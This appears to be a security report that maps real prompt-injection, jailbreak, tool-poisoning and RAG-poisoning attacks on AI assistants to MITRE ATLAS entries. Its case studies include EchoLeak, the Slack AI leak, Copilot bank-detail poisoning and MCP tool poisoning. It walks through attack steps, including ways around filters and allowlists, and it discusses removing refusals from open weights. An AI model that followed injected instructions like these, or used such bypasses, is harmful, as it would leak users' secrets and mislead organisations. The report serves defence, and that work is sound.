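| How the attack works | Kinds | What would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Overriding instructions | 78 | A model that always keeps to the right order of authority between instructions |
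| Persuasion and deception, such as role-play | 108 | Safety training that withstands manipulation |
| Disguising the request, such as by encoding it | 125 | A model that understands a request in any form |
| Using images, audio or video | 53 | Safety measures that work equally well for every type of input |
| Interfering with the model's internal workings | 13 | Protections in the model's architecture |

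None of MITRE's nine strategies specifically mentions images, audio or video.

There is a good case for keeping a single entry anyway. Jailbreak methods change every month as AI companies block old prompts and people find new ones. PromptRiskDB's copy from May 2026 lists eight strategies, and by July MITRE had added a ninth, which took one extra line and left the identifier unchanged. If every method had its own number, the catalogue would always be out of date, and MITRE would have to choose a name for each method. Iyer and colleagues found 29 names for GCG, an automated search for strings of text that stop a model from refusing. Attackers also combine methods, as HiddenLayer did with its false test environment and its encoded command. Whatever the method, defenders still need to know whether someone can get the model to do what it should refuse, and what that person could do then.

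The argument against using one entry for all jailbreaks is that different methods need different defences. A filter that decodes disguised text won't catch an attack spread across several messages that each look harmless. If an incident report lists only AML.T0054, readers can't tell which safeguard failed or whether their own company has the same weakness.

A few sub-techniques, sorted by the defence each one bypasses, would probably be better than either one entry or hundreds, because types of defence change much more slowly than prompts do. Changes to a model's weights most deserve their own sub-technique. Someone who has the weights can train the refusals out, or download a copy with them already removed. They can then run the model on their own computer, where the original developer's filters and system prompt don't apply.

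### The 2024 mitigations

PromptRiskDB lists three mitigations for LLM Jailbreak: alignment, guardrails and guidelines. All three are among the five that MITRE added in autumn 2024. Developers can align a model by giving it good answers to imitate, or by rewarding answers that people or another model rate highly.

MITRE recommends the same three mitigations for system-prompt extraction and data leakage as for jailbreaks. Its reason for using guidelines is word for word the same in all three cases, and so is its reason for using alignment. This gives little help to a company deciding which mitigation to spend money on.

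Older documents may also use the term "guardrails" differently. In 2024, Colter and colleagues used it for measures within the model's structure, and called controls between the user's input and the model "guidelines". In the 2026 data file, guardrails are the controls between users and the model.

Tests from 2025 and 2026 suggest that these safeguards make attacks harder but that none is reliable against a persistent attacker. All 13 models in the agent competition sometimes failed, although it tested injection rather than jailbreaks. Damianakis and Psounis note that automated attackers have also defeated training-based defences against injection.

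Alignment is weakest against someone who can alter the model's internals. Iyer and colleagues describe a 2026 attack in which Peng Zhang and Peijie Sun found two separate parts of a model's safety mechanism, one that recognises harmful requests and one that refuses them. Switching off both at a single layer of the network worked on about 98% of the requests in one benchmark and 95% in another, across seven models. The attack is a threat to models whose weights anyone can download. It is little evidence about models that customers can reach only through a company's website, because those customers can't alter the layers.

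A company's options for handling the remaining failures depend on what the attacker wants. If the attacker wants the model to act, for example by deleting files, the company can restrict the model's tools so that even a jailbroken model can't do much. If the harm is in the text itself, as with working malware, restricting tools doesn't help, and a filter on the model's output is the last chance to stop it.

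## Plugins, tools and the ways data gets out

An attacker who controls what a model does can use only the tools and data the model can reach. ATLAS first covered tools in October 2023, in the entry LLM Plugin Compromise (AML.T0053). MITRE renamed it AI Agent Tool Invocation in data v5.0.0, released in September 2025.

The new name is more accurate, because in most of the attacks that MITRE files under this entry, nobody has tampered with a plugin, as "plugin compromise" implies. As in the building firm's case, the tool works normally, and the model calls it because of the attacker's text. Security engineers call an assistant in this position a confused deputy, because it has authority that the attacker lacks, such as a login to the firm's mail system, and uses it for the attacker. This is why MITRE often files the entry under Privilege Escalation.

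An earlier version of MITRE's entry *AI Agent Tool Invocation* describes attackers using a model to call connected applications, retrieve data from connected sources and run code. On 31 July 2026 MITRE added another route, in which an agent opens an application indirectly, for example through a special link. In a case study of Google's Gemini, researchers at the security company SafeBreach sent a calendar invitation containing instructions, which Gemini read when the user asked about upcoming events. When the user later replied with something as ordinary as a thank-you, Gemini opened a link on the user's Android phone. The link started Zoom, which someone checking a list of Gemini's own tools could have missed, and Zoom streamed video to the attacker's meeting.

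Some tools also have ordinary bugs. In May 2026 Microsoft's Defender researchers described one in Semantic Kernel, Microsoft's framework for building agents. A search tool ran part of each search request as program code. The researchers' prompt made a hotel-search agent pass code in place of a city name, and the tool ran it on the host computer. Fixing the tool ended that attack, but no similar fix exists for an email tool that correctly sends the message a model generates.

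### The ChatGPT plugin leak

One of the three case studies behind the October 2023 entries was the ChatGPT Plugin Privacy Leak, which MITRE now titles ChatGPT Conversation Exfiltration (AML.CS0021). Johann Rehberger demonstrated it in May 2023 with WebPilot, a plugin that fetched web pages for ChatGPT. MITRE records seven steps:

1. Rehberger wrote a prompt telling ChatGPT to include an image in its answer, with the user's conversation in the image's web address. This is LLM Prompt Crafting (AML.T0065), under Resource Development.
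2. Rehberger put the prompt on a web page. This is Stage Capabilities (AML.T0079), also under Resource Development.
3. A user's question led ChatGPT to fetch the page through WebPilot. This is Drive-by Compromise (AML.T0078), under Initial Access.
4. ChatGPT followed the page's instructions and wrote the image into its answer. This is LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect (AML.T0051.001), under Execution.
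5. The chat window loaded the image, which sent the conversation to Rehberger's server. This is LLM Response Rendering (AML.T0077), under Exfiltration.
6. The prompt could also make ChatGPT call other plugins. In the demonstration, it called the travel company Expedia's plugin, which the user's request didn't require. This is AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0053), under Privilege Escalation.
7. The user lost their privacy and became an easier target for further attacks. This is the user-harm entry (AML.T0048.003), under Impact.

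Neither plugin was compromised, and the conversation had already leaked before step 6, the only step that MITRE files under the renamed entry. Step 6 still matters because it shows that text fetched by one plugin can trigger another. An unwanted travel search does little damage, but the same method could trigger a plugin that sends email.

Four of the seven entries, including the one for the leak, date from spring 2025, so the original record must have used broader labels for those steps. MITRE revised the record on 22 April 2025, a week after creating LLM Response Rendering.

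### How displaying an answer can leak data

Many chat applications format answers with Markdown, a notation in which a line of text can stand for an image at a web address. To show the image, the user's browser requests it from the server at that address. Addresses can carry extra text, which the server can record. If the model writes a password into the address, the browser sends the password to whoever runs the server. The user doesn't have to click anything and may see only a small picture.

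The model only writes text, and the user's own software makes the request that sends the data. A company could remove every email and web tool from its assistant and still leak data this way.

Links can carry data in the same way, but someone usually has to click them. In the 2023 Bing Chat demonstration, the hidden instructions made the chatbot encourage users to click a link whose address contained their personal details. MITRE files that step under Spearphishing via Social Engineering LLM (AML.T0052.000), presumably because the attack depended on persuading the user.

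The victim may also be someone other than the person chatting. In August 2025 researchers at the news site Cybernews tested Lena, Lenovo's customer-service chatbot. They asked an ordinary product question and added instructions that made Lena answer with web-page code, which the system saved in the chat history. When the researchers asked for a human, the support agent's browser ran the code as it displayed the transcript. The code read the agent's session cookie, which keeps a person logged in, and put it in the address of an image. The browser's request for the image delivered the cookie even though the image didn't exist. An attacker with a valid cookie might have been able to read other customers' conversations. Lenovo said it had taken corrective action.

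Developers can prevent many such leaks with a content security policy, which limits the sites a page can load content from. In November 2023, Google's Bard had a policy that allowed Google's own domains. Rehberger got around it by hosting the receiving program on Google Apps Script, which lets people run small programs at a Google-owned address. Google fixed the problem without changing the policy, and MITRE suggests that Google may now filter data out of image addresses. Such a policy protects a company only if outsiders can't receive data through any allowed site.

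### Collecting and sending data through tools

The building firm's assistant found the bank details in indexed files, but an agent can also use its tools to look up information, for instance in a live customer database. ATLAS covers this in Data from AI Services: AI Agent Tools (AML.T0085.001). Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0086) applies to any data sent out through a tool's inputs, such as the text of an email or a field in a customer record.

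Zenity's June 2025 demonstration, which MITRE records as AML.CS0037, used all of these routes. The researchers built a customer-service agent in Microsoft's Copilot Studio, modelled on one built by the consulting firm McKinsey. The agent watched an inbox for customer requests. For each request, it looked up the customer's history, chose a suitable consultant and emailed them the details.

Acting as outsiders, the researchers identified the inbox and sent prompts that made the agent disclose its data sources and tools. They then wrote a prompt that made the agent collect private records from its document index and customer database and email them out. Microsoft fixed the problem, and the original prompts no longer work, but MITRE warns that other prompts might still work.

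This agent was meant to handle requests automatically, so asking a person to approve every email would have defeated much of its purpose. But it only needed to email the firm's consultants. If the email tool had accepted only their addresses, the theft would have failed at the last step, even if the attacker fully controlled the model.

MITRE's definition of AML.T0086 refers to tools that can perform "write operations", such as sending a message or editing a document. This is too narrow, because a tool that only reads web pages can also send data out by requesting an address that contains it. MITRE itself applies the entry to such a case, which the security company Check Point demonstrated in February 2026. Check Point showed that malware could ask Grok or Microsoft Copilot to summarise a page on the attacker's site, with information about the infected computer in the page's address. The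 AI service sent the attacker that information when it fetched the page. A company that requires approval only for "write" tools would not prevent this.

### EchoLeak

EchoLeak was an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a user's work email and files. Aim Labs discovered it, and MITRE dates it to May 2025. Microsoft assigned it the number CVE-2025-32711 in the public list of software vulnerabilities. It is a good test of the catalogue because it hit a widely used product and the spring 2025 entries were only weeks old at the time.

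The attacker needed only to send the victim an email. The table lists MITRE's 12 steps in order, with the date of the release that added each entry.

| What happened | ATLAS entry | Added |
|---|---|---|
| The researchers wrote instructions designed to get past Microsoft's injection filter | LLM Prompt Crafting (AML.T0065) | March 2025 |
| They put the instructions in business text that Copilot was likely to retrieve | Retrieval Content Crafting (AML.T0066) | March 2025 |
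| They set up a server to receive the data | Stage Capabilities (AML.T0079) | April 2025 |
| They emailed the user | Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application (AML.T0093) | November 2025 |
| The harmless wording avoided suspicion | LLM Prompt Obfuscation (AML.T0068) | March 2025 |
| Copilot's software indexed the email | RAG Poisoning (AML.T0070) | March 2025 |
| The user later asked Copilot something, and it retrieved the email | LLM Prompt Injection: Triggered (AML.T0051.002) | September 2025 |
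| Copilot searched the user's emails and files | Data from AI Services: RAG Databases (AML.T0085.000) | September 2025 |
| Copilot's answer concealed the email's role and used a link format that Microsoft's link filter missed | LLM Trusted Output Components Manipulation (AML.T0067) | March 2025 |
| The user's software requested an image with the data in its address | LLM Response Rendering (AML.T0077) | April 2025 |
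| The request went through a Microsoft Teams address that the security policy allowed | Exfiltration via Cyber Means (AML.T0025) | Before October 2023 |
| A real victim could have lost confidential business data | External Harms (AML.T0048) | Before October 2023 |

Nine of EchoLeak's 12 steps had their current ATLAS entries by the end of April 2025, before the attack. An analyst could have filed the other three under broader entries, such as Indirect for the injection and LLM Data Leakage for the search. ATLAS therefore covered the attack well, including the way the data got out, although MITRE didn't create the case study until June 2026.

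None of the steps is AI Agent Tool Invocation or Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation. Copilot never sent an email, so requiring a person to approve outgoing messages wouldn't have helped.

Microsoft had several defences, and the researchers got past all of them. The innocent wording evaded the injection filter, the unusual link format evaded the link filter, and Teams provided an allowed route for the image request. Rehberger had used Google Apps Script in much the same way 18 months earlier.

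MITRE calls EchoLeak a zero-click attack because the victim didn't have to open the email or click a link. But the victim did have to ask Copilot a question that made it retrieve the attacker's email. MITRE's summary gives no figure for how often that would happen. Microsoft has since fixed the flaw, and MITRE reports no evidence that anyone exploited it against real victims.

### Instructions in a tool's description

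In the attacks on ChatGPT and Copilot, the malicious text was in a web page or an email, but it can also be in the tool itself. This became more pressing with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting tools to agents. An MCP server, which may belong to a stranger, offers a set of tools, each with a name, a description and a list of inputs. The agent's software copies the descriptions into the model's context as guidance on when and how to use each tool. The user may see only a shortened version.

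The security company Invariant Labs demonstrated the attack in April 2025. As MITRE records it in AML.CS0054, it worked like this:

1. The researchers set up an MCP server with a tool whose description contained hidden instructions, and the user connected an agent to it.
2. The user asked for something that the tool appeared to do.
3. Before calling the tool, the agent followed the instructions and read two files on the user's computer. One held a private key for logging in to other machines, and the other often holds passwords for other MCP servers.
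4. The agent put the contents of the files into an extra input of the tool without telling the user.
5. The agent called the tool, which sent the input to the researchers' server.

A poisoned tool can do damage even if the agent never calls it. The descriptions of all connected tools may be in the same context, so one tool's description can include instructions about another, such as where the email tool should send copies. MITRE calls this technique "tool shadowing."

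Models should give such descriptions little authority. Damianakis and Psounis summarise documents from several AI companies, which rank tool definitions from an application's developer near the top for trust and MCP descriptions at the bottom, with web pages. Under MCP, descriptions are untrusted by default. This is hard to apply because a model has to rely partly on a tool's description to use the tool. For example, it has to accept that the tool needs a city and a date but reject the claim that the tool also needs the user's private key.

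### Did the 2025 entries cover tool poisoning?

MITRE divides Invariant's attack into 11 steps. By the end of 2025, it had created ATLAS entries for seven of them, including the indirect injection, the reading of files and the exfiltration of data through a tool.

The other four steps concern the poisoned tool: publishing it, getting the victim to connect to it, the instructions in its description, and the agent's call to it. In 2025, analysts probably had to file these under general headings such as AI Supply Chain Compromise (AML.T0010), which covers attacks through the components a victim builds on. Modify AI Agent Configuration, added that September, covers tampering with an agent's settings, but Invariant changed nothing on the victim's computer, and the victim chose to connect the tool.

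ATLAS is for defenders, who need to know where injected text came from as well as how it is written. A poisoned tool description can return in every session until the user disconnects the tool, while a malicious web page affects only the conversations in which the agent reads it. A filter that checks only retrieved documents would also never examine the description. These differences weaken one argument that the 2025 entries were enough, which is that a poisoned description is just an indirect injection in a new place. Damianakis and Psounis treat MCP this way, as a new channel for familiar kinds of injected text, which makes sense for their survey because it classifies attacks by how the text is written.

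An incident in September 2025 gives a stronger reason for a separate entry. Postmark is a service that sends email for businesses. Someone unconnected with it registered the name postmark-mcp on npm, a public library of software packages, and published a working MCP server that let agents send email through Postmark. Once the server passed 1,000 downloads a week, the impostor released a new version that secretly blind-copied every email to the impostor.

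In this attack, the model called the right tool for its task, and the tool's code stole the email. No prompt injection was involved, so a model that resisted every injection would not have prevented the theft. Plugin Compromise, the name MITRE had dropped that same month, would have described the attack well.

MITRE files the Postmark theft under Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation. The definition that Zenity published with the September 2025 release covered only attackers who "use prompts" to invoke a tool, but MITRE has since widened it to include malicious tools. The Postmark case is probably also why the entry has the maturity label "realized". If so, the label isn't evidence that any criminal has stolen data by hijacking a model.

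### AI Agent Tool Poisoning

MITRE's data file dates AI Agent Tool Poisoning (AML.T0110) to 30 March 2026, a year after Invariant's demonstration. The case studies on Invariant and Postmark are dated 31 March, so MITRE probably released all three together, at the end of March or soon afterwards.

MITRE seems to have started with a narrower entry, *Publish Poisoned AI Agent Tool* (AML.T0104), which covers creating a poisoned tool and putting it where others will find it. Its number falls between those of entries dated 28 and 30 January 2026, so MITRE probably created it that week. At about that time, the researcher Jamieson O'Reilly uploaded a poisoned add-on to a registry for the personal agent ClawdBot, now called OpenClaw. Sixteen users downloaded and ran it in the first eight hours, but O'Reilly used the access only to warn them. By July 2026, MITRE had moved the publishing step into a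 broader entry, *Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts* (AML.T0115).

The earlier wording of AML.T0110 had a surprising flaw. MITRE's *AI Agent Tool Poisoning* describes the attack as "compromising benign tools already integrated into the agent's environment". Read literally, this leaves out Invariant's tool, which was malicious before anyone connected to it. MITRE rewrote the entry on 31 July 2026 to include tools that are malicious from the start, and added three sub-techniques:

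- **Definition and Instructions (AML.T0110.000)** covers malicious text in a tool's description or other documentation, as in Invariant's attack. MITRE labels it demonstrated.
- **Implementation (AML.T0110.001)** covers malicious code, as in the Postmark case. MITRE labels it realized.
- **Runtime Response (AML.T0110.002)** covers a tool that returns malicious text when the agent uses it. MITRE labels it feasible.

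Each form needs a different check. A reviewer can read a tool's full description before connecting it. For postmark-mcp, the reviewer would have had to inspect the code, and inspect it again after every update. Neither check is enough for a tool on someone else's server, which can return harmless answers during a review and malicious ones later, so the agent's software has to treat each answer as untrusted.

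The new text also excludes tools that work as intended but retrieve malicious content. In June 2025, for example, researchers at Backslash Security built an MCP tool that copied text from web pages, and used it with the coding assistant Cursor. A malicious page contained instructions for Cursor to run a command that would send out files containing passwords. Because the tool accurately returned the page's text, this was an indirect injection, not a poisoned tool. Cursor asked for the user's approval before running the command.

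Poisoned tools are attractive to attackers because, as MITRE's *AI Agent Tool* explains, compromising an agent through one tool can let them use its other tools. A tool that looks too trivial to review could therefore give an attacker access to the company's files if the same agent has another tool that can read them.

### Packages that do not exist

Models can also lead people to malicious software without any injection. The two hallucination entries from autumn 2024, Discover LLM Hallucinations (AML.T0062) and Publish Hallucinated Entities (AML.T0060), cover attackers who look for software packages, websites or email addresses that a model invents and then register them.

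The attack works only if the model invents the same name repeatedly. Researchers at Vulcan Cyber and Lasso Security found that ChatGPT repeatedly recommended installing a package called huggingface-cli when asked how to upload a model to Hugging Face, a public library of AI models. PyPI, the main public library for Python code, had no package with that name because the real program is part of a package with a different name. The researchers uploaded an empty package under that name and, according to MITRE, counted more than 30,000 downloads.

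Probably far fewer people were misled than there were downloads, since automated systems also download packages, and one company's systems may fetch the same package many times. But each download could have delivered malicious code if an attacker had registered the name first. The researchers also found that different models can invent the same name, so an attacker could use one model to find names that would mislead users of another.

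A coding agent that installs packages by itself increases the risk, because no one is there to notice an unfamiliar name. A company can prevent this by letting its agents install only packages from an approved list. Checking that a package exists wouldn't help, because the attacker would already have created it.

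## Poisoned retrieval data

An attacker who gets a document into the index behind a RAG system can change the system's answers without altering a tool or a package. MITRE added most of its entries on this kind of attack in March 2025, and two on theft through retrieval that September. It labels all of these entries "demonstrated".

### How a document gets into an answer

To make an index searchable by meaning, an embedding model turns each passage into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Passages with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. When a user asks a question, the software turns the question into a vector too, then copies the k passages with the most similar vectors into the language model's context, where k is a small number such as five.

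The usual measure is cosine similarity:

sim(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

Here q is the question's vector and d is the passage's. The software calculates q · d by multiplying the vectors' corresponding numbers and adding the results. |q| and |d| are the vectors' lengths. A score of 1 means the vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles.

A poisoned document, d\*, has to meet two conditions:

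1. The software retrieves it: sim(q, d\*) > t, where t is the score of the k-th best genuine passage.
2. It steers the answer: M(s, q, R) = a\*, where M is the model, s is the system prompt, R is the set of retrieved passages, including d\*, and a\* is the answer the attacker wants.

Suppose an employee of the building firm asks for the bank details of a supplier called Northgate. The vectors in this example have three numbers, which stand for payments, Northgate and everything else. Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers with no simple meaning. The question's vector, q, is (0.6, 0.8, 0). All the vectors have length 1, so the similarity is just q · d.

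| Passage | Vector | Similarity to the question |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's email with false bank details | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 0.96 |
| Genuine Northgate invoice | (0.48, 0.64, 0.6) | 0.80 |
| Northgate delivery schedule | (0, 0.8, 0.6) | 0.64 |
| Payroll policy | (0.8, 0, 0.6) | 0.48 |

If k = 2, the software retrieves the attacker's email and the genuine invoice. The email can rank below the invoice as long as it ranks above the delivery schedule. The model now has two account numbers, so the attack may still fail. The chance of success is the chance that the planted document is retrieved times the chance that, once retrieved, it steers the answer. If the email is retrieved for 8 in 10 wordings of the question, and the model then gives the false account number half the time, the attack works 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% of the time.

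The attacker could improve the second number by adding instructions for the model to the email, but this can reduce the first. A long paragraph of instructions has little to do with Northgate or payments, so it might move the email's vector to (0.48, 0.36, 0.8). The email's similarity would then fall to about 0.58, and the system would retrieve the delivery schedule instead.

### PoisonedRAG

Wei Zou, Runpeng Geng and colleagues tested both conditions on a large scale in *PoisonedRAG* (2024). They built each planted text from two parts, one for each condition. When the attacker couldn't inspect the retrieval software, the first part was the target question itself, which made the text score well as a match for that question. A language model wrote the second part, a passage that supported the false answer.

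In one test, the database held 2,681,468 genuine texts. The researchers planted five texts for each target question, about 0.0002% of the database, and Google's PaLM 2 gave the attacker's answer 97% of the time. In a MITRE case study on poisoning training data, researchers needed to change 0.01% of a dataset. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the five texts affect one question while poisoned training data can affect a model more widely. But they show that a large database gives almost no protection, because a planted text competes only with the few passages closest to the question.

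The 97% is a poor guide to how often an attack on a company would work. The researchers knew the exact question in advance, and the system retrieved five passages at a time, so their texts could fill all five places. When an attacker gets one email into an index, it usually shares the context with genuine documents, and the attacker has to guess what employees will ask. PaLM 2 is also long out of date.

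### The Copilot bank-details case

In August 2024, researchers at Zenity Labs showed how an outsider could use a single email to poison the data that Microsoft 365 Copilot retrieves. The aim was to make Copilot give the attacker's account details to an employee who asked for a supplier's bank details before paying it. MITRE records the demonstration as AML.CS0026 and divides it into 14 steps. Nine of the steps use entries from March 2025, most of which MITRE and Zenity developed from this case.

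The researchers first had to learn what Copilot searched. ATLAS calls this step Gather RAG-Indexed Targets (AML.T0064). An attacker starts with public documentation or access to the product and finds a place to plant text. The researchers found that Copilot indexed every email in an inbox, even if the recipient never opened it, so anyone who knew an employee's address could add to the index. A defender could stop the attack at this step by keeping mail from unknown senders out of the index until someone opens it. Keeping the indexing rule secret would help much less, because any Copilot customer can work it out by testing their own account.

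They then questioned Copilot about itself, which MITRE covers in Discover LLM System Information (AML.T0069). Copilot's answers revealed two kinds of detail about how its software arranges the context:

- Special Character Sets (AML.T0069.000): the markers that Copilot used for a passage from a document and for a citation.
- System Instruction Keywords (AML.T0069.001): words with a special meaning to the system, here the names of Copilot's search function and of the type of record that holds an email.

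MITRE recommends restricting access to stored prompt templates and filtering out answers that reveal internal markers. The first measure wouldn't have stopped these researchers, who never saw a template. It is safer to assume that attackers know the markers and to have the software remove them from every document before it reaches the model. The software could also use a new random marker for each request, so that attackers can't include it in an email they send beforehand.

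In Retrieval Content Crafting (AML.T0066), the attacker guesses what someone will ask and writes a passage that should score well against that question. The researchers' email contained the question about the supplier's bank details, followed by an answer with the attacker's account number. *PoisonedRAG* uses the same method, which works well for payments because people ask about them in predictable ways. A company can't prevent someone from writing such a passage, so its first chance to act is when the email arrives.

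The email also contained instructions to Copilot, disguised so that the recipient wouldn't notice them. The researchers had refined these instructions by trial and error on a separate copy of the product.

Copilot's software then indexed the email, a step that ATLAS calls RAG Poisoning (AML.T0070). MITRE files it under Persistence because the email stays in the search results, so the attack can work again each time someone asks a matching question, until somebody removes the email. MITRE's advice is word for word the same as for Retrieval Content Crafting: use guardrails to reject retrieved content that is untrusted, malicious, irrelevant or unsupported. "Untrusted" is hard to apply to a company's inbox, which is full of legitimate mail from strangers. D3FEND offers no more help, because it connects attacks to defences through the files, messages and other digital objects that both involve,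 and MITRE's *RAG Poisoning*, the D3FEND page for this technique, lists no such objects.

When an employee asked for the bank details, Copilot retrieved the email. The researchers had put the label for a document passage in front of the false details, so the model took them for a passage from a real document. This technique is False RAG Entry Injection (AML.T0071), which depends on the markers from the discovery stage. The attacker may also be able to give the false document a title, author and date. MITRE points out that the index has no separate record of the false document, so tools that monitor the index miss it and nobody can delete it directly. A defender has to find and delete the email that contains it. Removing the markers when the software indexes the email would stop this step.

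The instructions told Copilot to use only this email and disregard its other results, so one email was enough, whereas the attackers in *PoisonedRAG* could displace the genuine texts with five of their own. MITRE files the Copilot step under AI Agent Tool Invocation and describes the search plugin as compromised, although the researchers only changed what the model did with the results.

Finally, the email included instructions for how Copilot should cite its source. LLM Trusted Output Components Manipulation (AML.T0067) covers changes to any part of an answer that makes people trust it, such as its links, suggested next steps or tone. The sub-technique Citations (AML.T0067.000) covers wrong citations, invented citations, and correct citations to data that the attacker supplied. According to Zenity Labs, Copilot gave the wrong bank details while citing a reputable file.

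A company can prevent much of this by having ordinary software attach the citations. The software has a record of which passages it retrieved and who sent them, so it could mark the answer as coming from an outside email regardless of what the model generated. A payment rule outside the AI system would also work. MITRE recommends that staff protect themselves against deepfakes by verifying requests through an independent channel, such as a call to a known number, and the same call would expose a false account number.

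Nobody lost money in the demonstration. Microsoft said it was investigating the reports and continuously improving its protections. MITRE's record shows that the attack was possible on a major product, but not how often it would have fooled an employee, because the record includes no count of attempts.

### False information and instructions

The Copilot email contained both false information and instructions to the model. RAG Poisoning covers documents with either, but they are different problems.

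A retrieved document that contains instructions for the model is an indirect prompt injection. It can make an agent search other files or send messages, so it can do far more damage than one wrong answer. But a filter can look for text addressed to the model.

Such a filter would find nothing in a document that contains only false information, like a letter announcing that Northgate has changed banks. Damianakis and Psounis summarise a ranking of trust that puts retrieved documents at the bottom, with web pages. This ranking protects against instructions in the documents but not against false statements. The model is supposed to take its facts from the retrieved documents, so even if it resisted every injection, it could still repeat the wrong account number. Most of the planted texts in *PoisonedRAG* contained only false information.

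False information does harm only if someone acts on it, which gives people a chance to catch it first. The best technical defence is probably to record where each passage came from and to use more reliable sources for important facts. The building firm could keep its suppliers' account numbers in a database that only its finance staff can change, and have the assistant look them up only there.

An analyst can show in ATLAS whether a poisoned document contains instructions by listing LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect alongside RAG Poisoning if it does, and RAG Poisoning alone if it doesn't. ATLAS has no separate label for a document that only misinforms, so a reader who sees RAG Poisoning alone can't be sure whether the analyst found no instructions or just didn't list them.

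It can also be hard to decide when to use RAG Poisoning at all. In late November 2025, MITRE created AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning (AML.T0099), which covers planting text in a data source that an agent reads through a tool. The description mentions knowledge bases and search indexes, which RAG systems also search. MITRE distinguishes the entry from three others, but not from RAG Poisoning. Many agents now search documents by calling a search tool, so two analysts could easily file the same attack under different entries.

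MITRE's labels aren't consistent either. The email worm Morris II spreads by getting its message into a RAG database, and its case study has "RAG-Based Attack" in the title. But MITRE files that step under AI Agent Tool Invocation and doesn't list RAG Poisoning anywhere in the record. Readers who look up cases under RAG Poisoning will therefore miss one of the best-known examples.

### Slack AI

Twelve days after the Copilot case, the security company PromptArmor published an attack on Slack AI that used retrieval to steal information. In *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via indirect prompt injection*, the programmer Simon Willison (2024) explains that Slack AI answers questions from whatever the user can read in Slack, a workplace messaging service, including public channels, private channels and uploaded documents. The target was an API key, a password that programs use, which an employee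 had stored in a private channel.

MITRE records the attack as AML.CS0035. It worked like this:

1. The attacker, who had an ordinary account in the same Slack workspace, wrote a message that seemed to be about the API key, so that a search for the key would find it. The message also contained instructions for Slack AI.
2. The attacker created a public channel and posted the message there, and Slack AI indexed it. This is RAG Poisoning.
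3. The employee asked Slack AI for the key. The search returned both the attacker's message and the employee's private one.
4. Slack AI followed the instructions. Its answer looked like an error message, with a link for logging in again, and the address of the link contained the key.
5. If the employee clicked the link, the browser sent the key to the attacker's server.

The attacker never had access to the private channel. PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* adds that the victim didn't have to be a member of the public channel. An attacker could therefore post in a channel with no other members, where nobody was likely to notice the message.

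Slack's permissions worked as designed. Slack AI searched only what the employee could read and showed the answer only to the employee. The attack was possible because one context held both the private key and the attacker's instructions.

This form of the attack required an insider or a stolen account, but that requirement may have weakened shortly before the disclosure. ITPro's *Hackers could dupe Slack's AI features to expose private channel messages* reports that Slack AI could read only messages until 14 August 2024, when it gained access to files. After that, an outsider might have been able to hide the instructions in a document and wait for an employee to upload it. Willison mentions hidden text as a possible route, but PromptArmor's main demonstration used a message.

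The employee had to ask about the key and then click the link, whereas in EchoLeak the user's software sent the data by itself. A suspicious employee might have checked the address before clicking. OECD's *Slack AI Vulnerability Exposes Private Channel Data* (2024) reports that Slack has since patched the flaw.

MITRE files the link under LLM Response Rendering, although that entry describes images that load without a click. In the Bing Chat case, where the user also had to click a link, MITRE used an entry for social engineering. A reader comparing the two records could easily conclude that the data was extracted in different ways.

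### Stealing through retrieval

The two theft entries from September 2025 differ mainly in what the attacker takes:

- RAG Credential Harvesting (AML.T0082) covers passwords, keys and other credentials in documents that a company has indexed, often by accident. MITRE uses it for the key in the Slack AI case.
- Data from AI Services: RAG Databases (AML.T0085.000) covers any data from the index, which can include most of an organisation's internal documents, as Zenity notes.

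In both, the attacker gets a request to the assistant and obtains the contents of the index. Poisoning is one way to send that request, but an intruder with a stolen login can also ask the assistant for passwords, which is much quicker than reading through a company's files. In the Copilot Studio demonstration, outsiders made their request by email, and the agent retrieved every row of a file listing the owners of customer accounts.

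For both entries, MITRE recommends giving an assistant only the permissions of the person using it (AML.M0027). This helps when an assistant can read more than its users can. The Copilot Studio agent, for example, answered strangers' emails but could read the firm's customer records. The measure would have made no difference to Slack AI, which already had only the employee's permissions. It also wouldn't help against an intruder who has taken over an employee's account.

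A more reliable way to protect credentials is to keep them out of the index. Software can scan documents for text that looks like a key or password before indexing them, and the company can then move those secrets to a password manager. The scan will miss some, but the assistant can no longer retrieve the ones that are removed. Ordinary confidential documents have to stay in the index because employees need the assistant to find them. For those, the company has to rely on limiting what can leave the system, for example by not displaying links to unknown sites.

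MITRE also has an entry, AI Agent Tool Credential Harvesting (AML.T0098), for credentials that an agent finds through its tools instead of in a RAG database. It dates from the same day in November 2025 as the entry for poisoned tool data, and analysts have the same problem choosing between the RAG and tool versions.

### Attacks on working products since 2025

Research on attacks through retrieval has moved from question-answering databases to commercial assistants, but reliable success rates for assistants are harder to find. Damianakis and Psounis calculated a combined success rate of 2% for two earlier contests. One was LLMail-Inject, in which people sent emails to try to make an assistant misuse its tools. This rate isn't comparable to the 97% in *PoisonedRAG*, because it includes contestants' failed drafts and they had to get an assistant to take an action. *PoisonedRAG* tested a finished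 method that only had to change an answer.

EchoLeak, the 2025 attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, is closer to what a company would face. Like the bank-details attack, it began with an email that Copilot indexed and later retrieved. Outside mail could still enter the same context as confidential files, so Microsoft's changes after August 2024 apparently hadn't solved the underlying problem.

MITRE dates EchoLeak to May 2025, but according to Willison, Aim Labs had reported it to Microsoft in January. The March and April entries therefore came after the researchers had found the attack. Those entries described its main steps well because the bank-details case had already involved most of the same methods.

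Radware, another security company, demonstrated an attack called ZombieAgent on ChatGPT in September 2025. The researchers sent an email with hidden instructions to a Gmail account that the user had connected to ChatGPT. When the user later asked for help with the inbox, ChatGPT retrieved the email and followed its instructions to collect data from connected services. The user never had to open the email. According to MITRE's summary, dated July 2026, other connected services, such as Outlook, Google Drive and Teams, could also have carried the instructions.

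OpenAI had already tried to stop ChatGPT from leaking data in web addresses by preventing it from building or changing them. The researchers got around this by supplying a list of complete addresses, one for each character. ChatGPT opened them in the order that spelled out the stolen data, and the server recorded each request. A rule that allowed only approved sites would have blocked these requests, but it would have had the same weakness as a content security policy.

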